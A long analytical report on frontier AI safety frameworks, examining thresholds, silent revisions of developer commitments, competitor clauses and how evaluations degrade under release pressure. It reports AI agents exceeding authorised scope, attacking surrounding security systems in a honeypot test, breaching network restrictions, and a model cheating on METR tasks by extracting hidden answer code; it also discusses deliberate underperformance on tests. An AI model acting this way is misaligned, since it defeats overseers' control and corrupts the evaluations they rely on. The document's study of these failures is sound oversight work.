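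OpenAI also built a new test from the attack. It took the hardest tasks from the evaluation that the agents had been working on and added a honeypot, a tempting but forbidden way to succeed, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, run without its usual safeguards, tried to attack them in 56 percent of the tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI later added to Astra's system card that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

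OpenAI then required new models to pass alignment evaluations before its staff could use them. The company withheld GPT-6.1 Astra within weeks of Astra's release because the model had exceeded its authorised scope, broadly as the agents had in July.

| Link in the loop | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The attack led to the training pause and tighter controls | Documented | OpenAI gives the attack as the reason |
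| The attack led to the rewriting of the safety framework | Documented, with a second cause | Astra's possible Critical rating also contributed |
| The attack led to a new test for unauthorised action | Documented | OpenAI built the test from the same evaluation |
| The attack made unauthorised action a stricter criterion for release | Inferred | OpenAI has not published its bar from before July |
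| Failing that criterion stopped GPT-6.1 Astra | Documented | Jain gave this as a reason |
| Withholding it made the next version safer | Inferred | OpenAI planned to retrain the model to reward correct behaviour |

The link about the stricter criterion matters most and has the weakest support. OpenAI may have cared about unauthorised action before July and might have withheld a model like GPT-6.1 Astra anyway. But the warnings of May and June were also evidence of unauthorised action, and they didn't even stop a test, whereas similar behaviour stopped a product in September. The attack best explains the change, though lawsuits and general alarm about AI agents had also grown.

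Outside investigators examined only part of this. METR and Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy AI, published an analysis of the agents' behaviour, but OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). The ignored warnings came before that period and the changes to training and release came after it, so the public depends on OpenAI's own account of both.

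This is a balancing loop, since each step works against the behaviour that started it. It was slow to start, and the damage that triggered it was to another company. It had to run again in September, when another agent got through a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions and the company again stopped work on its most capable models. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI resumed training only after cutting off those models' internet access.

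On 19 August, Anthropic said its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Within a fortnight, it disclosed that it too had paused some training, because Claude had taken unauthorised actions. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet set security criteria before going back, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). At both companies, incidents during testing did more to stop training than any planned evaluation score.

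### Why safeguards are common and cancellation is rare

Developers add safeguards after nearly every worrying result, and they now often limit the riskiest abilities to selected users. Pauses became more common in the summer of 2026. Cancellations are still rare, and Axios wrote of OpenAI and Anthropic in August that "neither is stopping".

A rough calculation suggests why. Suppose Alder thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its new model has crossed a threshold, in which case releasing it without safeguards would do $2 billion of harm. The expected harm is $400 million, which is more than the $300 million Alder expects to earn from the model, so if its managers count harm to everybody, they shouldn't release it without safeguards. Safeguards that cost $50 million and prevent 90 percent of the harm would reduce the expected harm to $40 million. Releasing the model with them would then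 be worth $210 million overall, compared with zero for cancelling it.

Alder should cancel only if the safeguards would prevent less than 37.5 percent of the harm. An uncertain test result is therefore often enough to justify safeguards but rarely enough to justify cancellation, even for well-intentioned managers. However, the decision now depends on how well the safeguards work, which Alder itself estimates shortly before launch. If the true figure is 30 percent and the safety team reports 90, Alder releases a model that it should have cancelled.

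The more demanding forms of restraint were also less closely tied to published thresholds. The three precautionary ratings before Astra followed rules that Anthropic and OpenAI had written in advance, and each model was released on the terms those rules allowed. When Anthropic limited Mythos and postponed pretraining, and when OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, managers relied on their own judgement of what was good enough. Astra falls between these two groups, because a written threshold required the safeguards but an incident had already stopped some of the work. With so few cases, this pattern could be chance, but it would fit the idea that companies write rules they expect to be able to meet and decide on more demanding restraint case by case.

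A company can choose to delay a release at its own expense, even when no rule requires it. Anthropic held back its first Claude in the summer of 2022, a year before it had a safety framework, because Amodei feared setting off a race. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, and the race began anyway. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* estimated that Anthropic's decision probably cost it billions of dollars. Amodei told the magazine he suspected the decision was right but called it "not totally clear-cut".

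If a developer decides at its own discretion when to pause, nobody else can plan around it. A rival that can't tell what would make Anthropic pause, or for how long, has no reason to pause with it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) in September that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" rather than ad hoc decisions to slow down.

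### The models nobody hears about

All of this evidence comes from disclosed decisions. Companies announce the models they release but have no general duty to announce the ones they abandon, so outsiders may never learn about a model that was dropped before it had a public name.

Even when a developer has publicly named a model, the reason it wasn't released may stay unclear. In June 2024 Anthropic said it would release Claude 3.5 Opus later that year. It didn't, and the promise was removed from its website, as Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* noted. Bloomberg reported that the timetable had slipped. The research firm SemiAnalysis claimed that the model had turned out well and that Anthropic was using it to improve Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was much cheaper to run. Asked about the model on a podcast, Amodei said only that it would arrive "at some point", according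 to The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline*. Nobody gave safety as the reason, but a delay for safety reasons would have looked the same to the public.

Suppose that a group of developers finishes 20 models in a year. They release 16 and abandon four because of bad safety results, but announce only one of the four cancellations. An outsider counts 17 models and one cancellation, a rate of 6 percent, when the true rate is 20 percent. If the three unannounced models were instead abandoned because they were too expensive to run, the true rate of cancellation for safety reasons would be 5 percent, but the outsider would still calculate 6 percent.

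Companies also have some choice about which cases become public. OpenAI confirmed that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra while the company was under investigation and calling for an industry slowdown, when it could benefit from being seen to hold back a model. A developer that dislikes a test result but releases the model unchanged has no such reason to talk about it. The known cases may therefore undercount both quiet cancellations and ignored results, and outsiders cannot tell which undercount is larger.

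The public learned about the research model that led the attack on Hugging Face only because of that attack. OpenAI never meant to release the model, so no launch or cancellation would have revealed it. An evaluator embedded at a developer could keep a list of every large model the developer trains, with the test results and the reason for releasing or dropping each one. Without such a list, outsiders can't calculate how often a bad result stops a release.

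## Do thresholds hold when a model approaches them?

Some thresholds have held, including those that led Anthropic to add safeguards to Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI to add them to GPT-6 Astra. But a developer that writes its own thresholds can change them instead of violating them. Anthropic has removed or redefined thresholds that its models were close to reaching. Across the industry, most revisions have weakened more existing commitments than they strengthened.

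Outsiders need to know what changed to judge whether a revision was justified. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how often developers disclose what they changed.

### How Zhu traced the changes

Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, collected the public versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks. The collection has 43 framework files and nine companion documents. Nine of the framework files replaced an earlier file without a new version label. Five developers (Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic and Nvidia) had published only one version, so changes over time could be compared for the other seven.

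Zhu followed individual commitments through twelve revisions, making 710 entries. Zhu treated any statement that the developer will or "may" do something as a commitment, and classified each one as kept, strengthened, weakened, removed, moved to another document or newly added. A change counts as material if it alters what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who acts on it, how firmly it binds, what the developer discloses or what follows from a test result. Zhu counted a commitment as weakened if it became stronger in one respect but weaker in another.

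The next step was to read the developer's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or a blog post. A change is announced if someone who read only that account would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. It is partially announced if the account mentions the commitment, or the group it belongs to, without giving the direction or substance. Otherwise it is silent. Microsoft, for example, used to discuss improvements to its framework every six months and now does so at least every twelve. Its changelog mentions "adjusting the update cadence". This is a partial announcement because a reader couldn't tell whether the discussions had become more or less frequent.

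### What the developers left out

Eight of the twelve revisions came with an account of the changes, and those eight contain 392 material changes. Developers announced 140 of these, partially announced 134 and did not mention 118. Zhu calculates the silent revision rate in two ways. The strict rate counts partial announcements as silent, which gives (118 + 134) ÷ 392, or 64 percent. The lenient rate counts only the 118 unmentioned changes, which gives 30 percent.

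| Revision | Material changes | Weakened, removed or moved | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0, October 2024 | 79 | 47 | 56% | 15% |
| OpenAI beta to 2, April 2025 | 42 | 30 | 57% | 24% |
| DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0, September 2025 | 32 | 17 | 75% | 41% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 version, February 2026 | 21 | 9 | 86% | 62% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0, February 2026 | 86 | 56 | 67% | 31% |
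| Meta 1.1 to 2, April 2026 | 81 | 11 | 67% | 42% |
| DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1, April 2026 | 27 | 6 | 48% | 11% |
| Naver 2024 version to 2.0, July 2026 | 24 | 11 | 71% | 25% |
| xAI, four revisions, 2025 to 2026 | 88 | 43 | No account | No account |

Long accounts were hardly more informative than short ones. The material Zhu counted as Anthropic's account of version 3.0 ran to more than 14,000 words but did not mention 27 of the 86 changes. Accounts that listed more separate items tended to be more informative, though eight revisions are too few to be sure. The most complete account is a redline, a marked-up copy that shows every edit. Anthropic has published redlines for five revisions, but not for version 3.0, its largest revision. California and the European Union now impose duties on developers that make revisions, but neither requires them to list each changed commitment.

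Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75 percent) weakened, removed or moved a commitment. Developers were also less open about weakening commitments than about strengthening them. By the strict measure, 130 of 187 weakenings (70 percent) were silent, compared with 28 of 54 strengthenings (52 percent).

That gap almost disappears under the lenient measure, at 33 and 30 percent, so developers were about equally likely to leave out a weakening or a strengthening altogether. But they mentioned a subject without saying how it had changed for 37 percent of weakenings, compared with 22 percent of strengthenings. Zhu draws no conclusion about motive, and suggests that the staff who write changelogs may simply want to promote what they have added.

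### How far to trust the count

Zhu was the only human who coded the documents. Claude, Anthropic's own model, did the first pass and three repeat runs, and Zhu settled the disputed cases. Two other Claude models then coded a sample of fifty changes. They agreed well with Zhu on which changes were material, but less well on whether developers had announced them. Their scores for agreement on announcements were 0.59 and 0.60, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Researchers usually require at least 0.667 even for tentative conclusions. The models and Zhu mostly disagreed over whether a change was announced or only partially announced.

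When Zhu re-examined the disputed entries, the strict rate fell only from 67 to 64 percent, but the lenient rate fell from 53 to 30 percent because many changes first marked as silent had been mentioned vaguely somewhere. The finding that developers fail to explain most changes clearly is therefore more reliable than any figure for how many they don't mention at all.

The count also gives every commitment the same weight. Microsoft's less frequent discussions count as one weakening, and so does a developer dropping its promise to pause. A developer that loosened ten reporting rules but tightened its rule on releasing dangerous models would look worse than one that did the reverse.

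The 75 percent figure leaves out 173 new commitments, 57 of them in Meta's revision. Counting every addition as a strengthening would lower the share of weakenings to 48 percent. That would be too generous, since some additions require very little, but companies did add commitments while loosening older ones. Zhu had no comparison group, so nobody knows whether revisions of aviation or banking standards would show a smaller share of weakenings.

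### The wording before and after

Some changes are important enough to judge without any counting. Zhu reprints the old and new text for each of these.

| Developer | Earlier wording | Later wording | Did the developer announce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | Pause scaling or delay deployment if safety procedures can't keep up | "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" | No |
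| OpenAI, beta to 2 | "continue to enable external research and government access" | Outside evaluation at OpenAI's discretion | No |
| DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates" | "substantially accelerating from historical rates" | Partially |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | "Do not release" a high-risk model | "Deploy with mitigations" | Yes |

Anthropic omitted the first of these changes from its changelog, where it also wrote that it was maintaining its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. The two are compatible if its interim measures were adequate, but its chief executive and the official in charge of the policy now decided whether to accept those measures.

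Google DeepMind's announcement described its thresholds as "sharpened", although the company had removed the only number from the one for AI research. The old version of that threshold covered a model that "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development, while the new one covers only a model that "has been used" to do so, a change Zhu does not discuss. DeepMind could previously have acted on a test result before anybody used the model for research, but now the acceleration has to happen first.

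Meta announced its change openly, and the practical difference may be smaller than the labels suggest. Under the old rule, Meta was also supposed to reduce a high-risk model to moderate risk. Under the new one, it needs strong evidence that the safeguards withstand attack before it can deploy the model. Meta made a less visible change in March 2025, when it replaced its framework file without changing the version number. The new file no longer covered models that only match the most capable ones available, so Meta, which was trying to catch up, had exempted its own models until they moved ahead.

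xAI explained none of its revisions. It used to require that a model be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty, before deployment. That was a low standard, but outsiders could check it. In June 2026 xAI replaced the number with a general promise to apply acceptance criteria to each risk.

### What replaced Anthropic's promise to pause

The second version of Anthropic's policy kept part of the original promise. Under the *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025, the company could deploy or store a model if its abilities were far enough below the thresholds, or if the ASL-3 safeguards were in place and a further assessment had shown that nothing stronger was needed. The company also promised to pause training if a model still in training became as capable as one that required ASL-3 security before that security was ready.

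In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic promises to keep its ASL-3 protections whatever other companies do. It presents stronger measures, including security against the most capable states, as recommendations for the whole industry that it can't commit to following alone. Its reason is a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic accepts that this situation has not yet arisen, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

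Two kinds of document partly fill the gap. In a Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic sets public, non-binding goals and grades its own progress. In a Risk Report, published every three to six months, it estimates the overall danger from its models and explains why it thinks the benefits justify that danger. If its argument for going ahead relies heavily on rivals' models being dangerous too, the report must be approved by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company. Anthropic must get an outside review only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version is so heavily redacted that readers can't assess its conclusions.

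*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, written by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, gives a further reason for the change. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold would have set Anthropic back a great deal, perhaps even forcing it to pause, so it had an incentive not to declare it. Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first but came to prefer it. They thought Anthropic had three options: pause and fall behind, keep the promise and use its escape clause, or drop the promise and explain why. They considered the last option the most honest.

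They also saw that Anthropic had given up a believable way to signal that it thought its models were dangerous, because a pause would have been costly. They think a Risk Report that describes an unacceptable danger and then justifies deployment would not have the same effect on governments. Other developers might also copy the weaker commitments without the new reports. And they argue that if collective action is the problem, Anthropic should have been campaigning harder for regulation. Amodei has since proposed much stronger laws, which answers part of that criticism.

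### How a rival's release can lower a company's obligations

Anthropic's 2023 policy had a very narrow competitor clause. As Williams and Freund recount, the company could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help to prevent it. The second version widened the clause to cover any rival about to cross a threshold without equivalent protections. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its framework, announced in the changelog, that lets it adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. Google DeepMind followed in September 2025 by allowing its deployment decisions to consider how risky its models are relative to competitors' models.

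Suppose Alder has a clause like OpenAI's, and its safeguards for a Critical model stop 95 percent of attacks. Its rival Birch then releases an equally dangerous model whose safeguards stop only 60 percent. The clause now lets Alder relax its own safeguards, and it drops to 75 percent to make its model cheaper to run and less likely to refuse honest customers. A third developer, Cedar, has a similar clause and was aiming for 95 percent because Alder had reached it. Neither competitor now meets that level, so Cedar lowers its target too. Birch, the least careful of the three, has started a reinforcing loop, because when it plans its next model, no competitor's safeguards are strong enough to make it embarrassed about its own.

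The case for such a clause is that attackers will use whichever model is easiest to misuse. Once Birch's model is available, Alder's last 20 percentage points of protection may prevent very little extra harm, while customers still face all of its drawbacks. This argument is strongest if anyone one model refuses can easily switch to an equally capable one.

This reasoning doesn't work for accidents, because Birch's carelessness doesn't make Alder's model any safer. If each company has a 5 percent chance of losing control of a model with catastrophic results, and the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 9.75 percent (1 − 0.95²). A clause that covers every kind of danger therefore allows a company to relax protections that would still reduce risk.

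Under Anthropic's current clause, by contrast, the company starts with fewer obligations and takes on more when rivals are careful or far behind. Its duties to delay apply only to models that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams.

| What Anthropic knows about its rivals | Must it delay until the risk is contained? |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that none will soon have a highly capable model | Yes, as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
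| Strong evidence that all who have or will soon have one can contain the risk | Yes, until its protections are at least as good as theirs |
| One of them has such a model and can't contain the risk | No |
| It can't tell | No |

Suppose Anthropic has a highly capable model and nobody else is close. It must delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. If a rival then launches a comparable model with poor safeguards, Anthropic no longer has a significant lead, so the obligation in the first row ends. The second row doesn't apply either, because it requires good protections at every competitor with such a model. The rival's release therefore ends Anthropic's duty to delay, even though it increases the total danger.

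The last row may matter more in practice. Developers keep their unreleased models secret, and Amodei says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. So Anthropic would seldom have clear evidence that nobody else was close, or strong evidence that everybody else was safe. Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in, and says it will use its best judgement.

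One part of the clause can only raise standards. If a rival adopts a much better protection that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic must make a significant effort to match it, but doesn't have to delay anything in the meantime. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) added that the company would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations too. A rival deciding whether to hold back can't rely on this, because it doesn't commit Anthropic to pausing. Anthropic was always free to pause, and the training delay it announced in November is an example.

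### Revisions made when a model was close

Zhu's study has no data on the models' capabilities, so it can't show whether developers change thresholds because a model is near them. The dates of Anthropic's revisions allow a rough check for one company.

Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard on 14 May 2025, the same month it first applied ASL-3 to a model. The standard already excluded the most sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state from the threats it covered. The revision excluded all sophisticated insiders, as well as any insider whom a state had compromised. Anthropic announced the change and argued in the policy's changelog that the biological danger came mainly from large numbers of people getting round the safeguards, and that a theft by one of a few employees would hardly affect that danger. This argument concerns the danger itself, so it could justify the revision,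 but the revision also gave Anthropic an easier standard to meet when the safeguards took effect.

The clearest case of a threshold that didn't hold came in February 2026. Anthropic's policy then included a threshold, AI R&D-4, for a model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to write an affirmative case identifying the main ways the model might pursue harmful goals of its own and explaining how the company had reduced the risk. On 10 February, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy dropped AI R&D-4 and kept only the more distant of the old policy's two AI R&D thresholds.

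When Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed a biological threshold, it treated the threshold as crossed. It took a similar precaution here by promising a sabotage risk report for every later model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6. Anthropic therefore kept much of the analysis, and Risk Reports now include some of it. But it no longer has a rule requiring a case that the risk from a model at this level is acceptable.

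Anthropic made a third revision in May 2026, the month before it released Claude Fable 5. This one changed the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. In April the threshold covered models that could "significantly help" skilled teams make weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. By July, according to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), it covered models that could replace the rare specialists such a team would otherwise have to recruit, for weapons at least as destructive as COVID-19. The weapon can now be less destructive, but the model has to contribute much more. A model that gave an expert team a great deal of help, but didn't replace its specialist, could have crossed the old threshold and would stay below the new one. Anthropic explained in its changelog only that the revision would "better track the threat model of concern", although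 it also published a redline.

Some changes came earlier. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, and that some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques. It then extended the deadline to six months, arguing that the shorter one had led to rushed work. Because Anthropic disclosed both the missed deadline and its reason for the extension, outsiders could at least challenge the decision.

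Some dangers have no threshold. Williams and Freund noticed that version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy no longer mentioned cyber operations, which the company had previously listed as a capability under assessment. Two months later, Anthropic used its own judgement to restrict Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's cybersecurity abilities.

### The twofold-acceleration threshold

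The threshold that remained in version 3.0 concerns AI that speeds up AI research, and Anthropic has defined it in three ways in five months. It also determines which models count as highly capable, and therefore when Anthropic's competitor clause can require a delay and when outside review may become compulsory.

Under Anthropic's February 2026 wording, a model reached the threshold if it could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". This could mean doubling the pace of progress or doubling researchers' productivity. In April Anthropic said it meant the pace of progress. The two can differ a lot, because researchers who write software twice as fast may still have to wait for their experiments to run on the same number of chips.

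In Anthropic's example, developers in a normal year use 3 times as much computing power and make their algorithms 3 times as efficient, which increases effective scale ninefold. Two normal years would increase it 81-fold (9 × 9), so progress has doubled only if effective scale grows 81-fold, rather than 18-fold, in one year.

The April version also replaced the 2018 to 2024 baseline with the rate Anthropic would expect if AI had made no significant contribution to the research. It had to be plausible that automation caused much of the difference between that rate and the current one. Models would also reach the threshold if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost.

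In July Anthropic added the condition that progress must also be double the fastest rate the company had sustained, over at least three generations of models, before AI contributed significantly. It also replaced the April requirement that the trend "could lead" to still faster progress with a requirement that this "seems likely".

Suppose Alder's models gain 12 points a year on some index of ability, the same as in its best years before AI helped with research. Easy improvements have run out, and Alder thinks it would now gain only 5 points a year without AI. The April definition requires double that pace, or 10 points, so Alder meets it if the other conditions hold. The July definition also requires double its best pace from before AI helped, or 24 points, so with the same models Alder falls far short.

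Anthropic described this case in its changelog and defended the result. It argues that if AI is only making up for a slowdown elsewhere, there could be a strong case for expecting progress to stay steady, and that the threshold is meant to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement. That is a reasonable definition of runaway progress, but Anthropic's recommendations for models at this threshold also include protection against theft by powerful states and misuse by its own staff. Someone who stole Alder's model would get a system that more than doubles the pace of AI research, regardless of the slowdown in Alder's other sources of progress.

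### Has Anthropic's pace doubled?

Anthropic concluded in September 2026 that it had not reached the threshold. Claude was then leading about a quarter of the company's research and development tasks, which is far from replacing the research staff. It is harder to judge whether AI had doubled the rate of progress.

METR estimated in November that Anthropic's pace on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in a year. This estimate does not contradict the finding that the company had not crossed its threshold, because the two measure different things.

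| Measure | What has to speed up | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind 2.0, February 2025 | AI progress, with "2x" as an example | 2020 to 2024 |
| DeepMind 3.0, September 2025 | AI progress, "substantially" | Historical rates |
| Anthropic 3.0, February 2026 | AI progress, twofold | 2018 to 2024 |
| Anthropic 3.1, April 2026 | Overall capabilities, twofold | The rate expected without significant help from AI |
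| Anthropic 3.4, July 2026 | Overall capabilities, twofold | That rate and the best sustained rate before AI helped significantly |
| METR's estimate, November 2026 | Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks, about twofold | A year earlier |

The choice of baseline can change the answer in either direction. Suppose Alder gained 12 points last year, with some help from AI, and 24 this year. An evaluator who compares the two years finds that its pace has doubled. If Alder has also bought many more chips, it might have gained 15 points this year without AI, and its 24 points would fall short of the 30 needed to reach Anthropic's threshold. But if it would have gained only 10 points without AI, and had never sustained more than 10 before AI began to help, it would need 20 and would already have passed the threshold.

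The two assessments also cover different tasks. Models tend to improve fastest where success is easy to define and check, because developers can train on those tasks directly. If progress doubled on those tasks but rose by half on vaguer work, such as choosing which research question to pursue, overall capabilities would have less than doubled. METR's estimate therefore doesn't contradict Anthropic's conclusion, but it makes that conclusion much less secure. METR attributed much of the increase to AI, as the threshold requires, and a twofold rise within one year leaves little margin below the threshold if the trend continues.

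DeepMind's old wording would have been easier to apply to a finding like this. An evaluator could have estimated progress from 2020 to 2024, doubled it and compared the result with current progress. Under the new wording, somebody at DeepMind has to decide what counts as substantial. Anthropic kept its number but made the baseline depend on how fast its researchers would have progressed without AI. Nobody can observe that rate, and the company makes the estimate itself.

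## Can an evaluation stay accurate once a release depends on it?

An evaluation can stay accurate when a release depends on it, but mostly when it finds a dangerous ability. A model that succeeds at the test has the ability, whatever the tester hoped to find. A model that fails may still have it, because the tester may have done too little to elicit it or the model may have deliberately underperformed. A company that would lose money from a high score has little reason to investigate either possibility thoroughly.

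This is an example of Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart, an economist who advised the Bank of England, observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down once a government relies on them to steer the economy. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its familiar wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Alder's biology questions tracked danger fairly well while nobody needed a low score. Once a launch depends on scoring below 55 percent, Alder benefits from anything that lowers the score, even if the model stays just as dangerous.

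A misleading result can come from honest measurement error, from the developer's choices or from the model's behaviour. Honest error would exist even if nothing depended on the result, but a developer can take advantage of it, sometimes without meaning to. Suppose Alder's model belongs above the warning line, but the test is noisy enough to put it below the line 30 percent of the time. If the team tries four versions of the test and reports the lowest score, the chance of a falsely reassuring result rises to 76 percent (1 − 0.7⁴). The team can do this without falsifying anything, and may sincerely believe that the lowest-scoring version was the best designed.

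### What three successes in ten attempts show

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps and, by its estimate, would take a human expert 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

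On the same ten attempts, Mythos would cross a threshold for models that can complete the attack at least once, but stay below one for models that complete it more often than not. A developer that settles the threshold's wording after seeing the results can therefore decide whether the model crossed it.

The better wording depends on whether defenders would notice a failed attempt. With a 30 percent chance of success per attempt, an attacker who could try five times unnoticed would have an 83 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.7⁵), if the attempts were independent. If a failed attempt would alert the defenders, the success rate per attempt matters more. AISI's network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI concluded only that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them.

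The result also depends on the number of attempts. If the true success rate is 30 percent, a tester who stops after three attempts has a 34 percent chance of seeing no success (0.7³) and reporting that the model can't complete the attack. With ten attempts, the chance of seeing no success falls to 2.8 percent (0.7¹⁰). But even three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level, so Mythos's true success rate might have been more than half.

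AISI later tested a newer version of the same model, which finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. That result would reverse the verdict under the "more often than not" wording. The difference could be due to chance. If both versions had a true success rate of 45 percent, their results would still differ by at least three successes about 26 percent of the time. But in 3 of 10 attempts, the newer version also completed a second simulated network, which no model had completed before. The newer version was probably more capable, so a developer that had tested only the earlier one would have underestimated the model it was about to release.

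### How a developer's choices lower a score

A developer can lower a model's score by limiting how many tokens it can use. In one set of cybersecurity tests, AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare models from different years. It warns that this limit understates what they can do. Under the limit, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt. When AISI removed the limit, GPT-5.5 also solved the sixth on every attempt. On the simulated company network, Mythos was still improving when it reached a limit of 100 million tokens. A developer could choose a low limit for convenience, and readers of its system card would learn little from the score unless the developer also published the limit.

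Developers also choose which tests to report. Bowen and colleagues found in 2025 that Google's report on Gemini 1.5 covered only the model with its safeguards, while Anthropic reported only on versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 that seldom refused requests. Meta wrote only that it had "not detected a meaningful uplift" in what malicious people could do with Llama 3.1, so outsiders could not tell how thoroughly it had tested the model.

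Short testing periods have a similar effect. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. A person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous abilities were found only two months into testing. A former employee also complained that OpenAI ran safety tests on earlier versions than the ones it released. OpenAI replied that the versions were practically identical. AISI's results for Mythos are a reason to check such claims, though this one may be true of versions a week apart. OpenAI gave METR the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026.

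A developer can also spoil a test by accident. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that in September 2026 Anthropic published a review in which a Claude model criticised the company's risk assessment. One criticism was that some evaluations had leaked into the training data because a mechanism for keeping them out had failed repeatedly. Anthropic called the criticisms fair. A model trained on a test may remember the answers, and it may also behave better on the test without being safer.

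### Tests that models have outgrown

A test reaches its ceiling when the best models get nearly everything right. The newer version of Mythos solved all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt, even with the token limit. AISI says that without the limit, success rates are so high that it can't calculate how long a task the models can handle.

When a model can solve even the hardest tasks in a test, the test shows that the model has reached that level but not how far beyond it the model has gone. If a developer's threshold lies above the hardest task, the test can't show whether the model has crossed it. The release decision then depends more on judgement, which commercial pressure can influence more easily than a score.

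METR has the same problem with the tasks it uses to track AI's ability to do AI research. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are getting harder to measure. METR has added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models are still far below the maximum score on such tasks, but people have to mark the answers, which takes longer and gives them more to disagree about.

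Models may reach the top score on some tests before they are as capable as the scores suggest. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that test designers favour tasks that a computer can mark, while real work is messier. He points to data from OpenAI and Google showing that models handle much shorter tasks in real research than the benchmarks imply. If he is right, an alarming score can also mislead, by overstating how useful a model would be to an attacker or a researcher in practice.

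### When a model cheats

METR summarises a model's ability as its 50 percent time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it calculated the time horizon in three ways but couldn't settle on a figure (METR, 2026). The model exploited bugs in the test environment or used forbidden strategies more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

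| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | None given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that the model was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos under METR's usual rule, which counts cheating as failure. Counting cheating as success raises the model's estimated time horizon more than twentyfold, to nearly seven working weeks. The usual rule understates the model's ability if it could have solved some of those tasks without cheating, while counting cheating as success overstates its ability if it could not. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating avoids both assumptions but removes all the data for several of the most informative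 long tasks, so the range of the estimate extends to more than five working years.

METR considered none of the three estimates robust. It still concluded that the model hadn't reached OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement, based on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. That conclusion may well be correct, but because cheating had made the independent measurement unreliable, METR had to depend more on evidence from the company it was evaluating.

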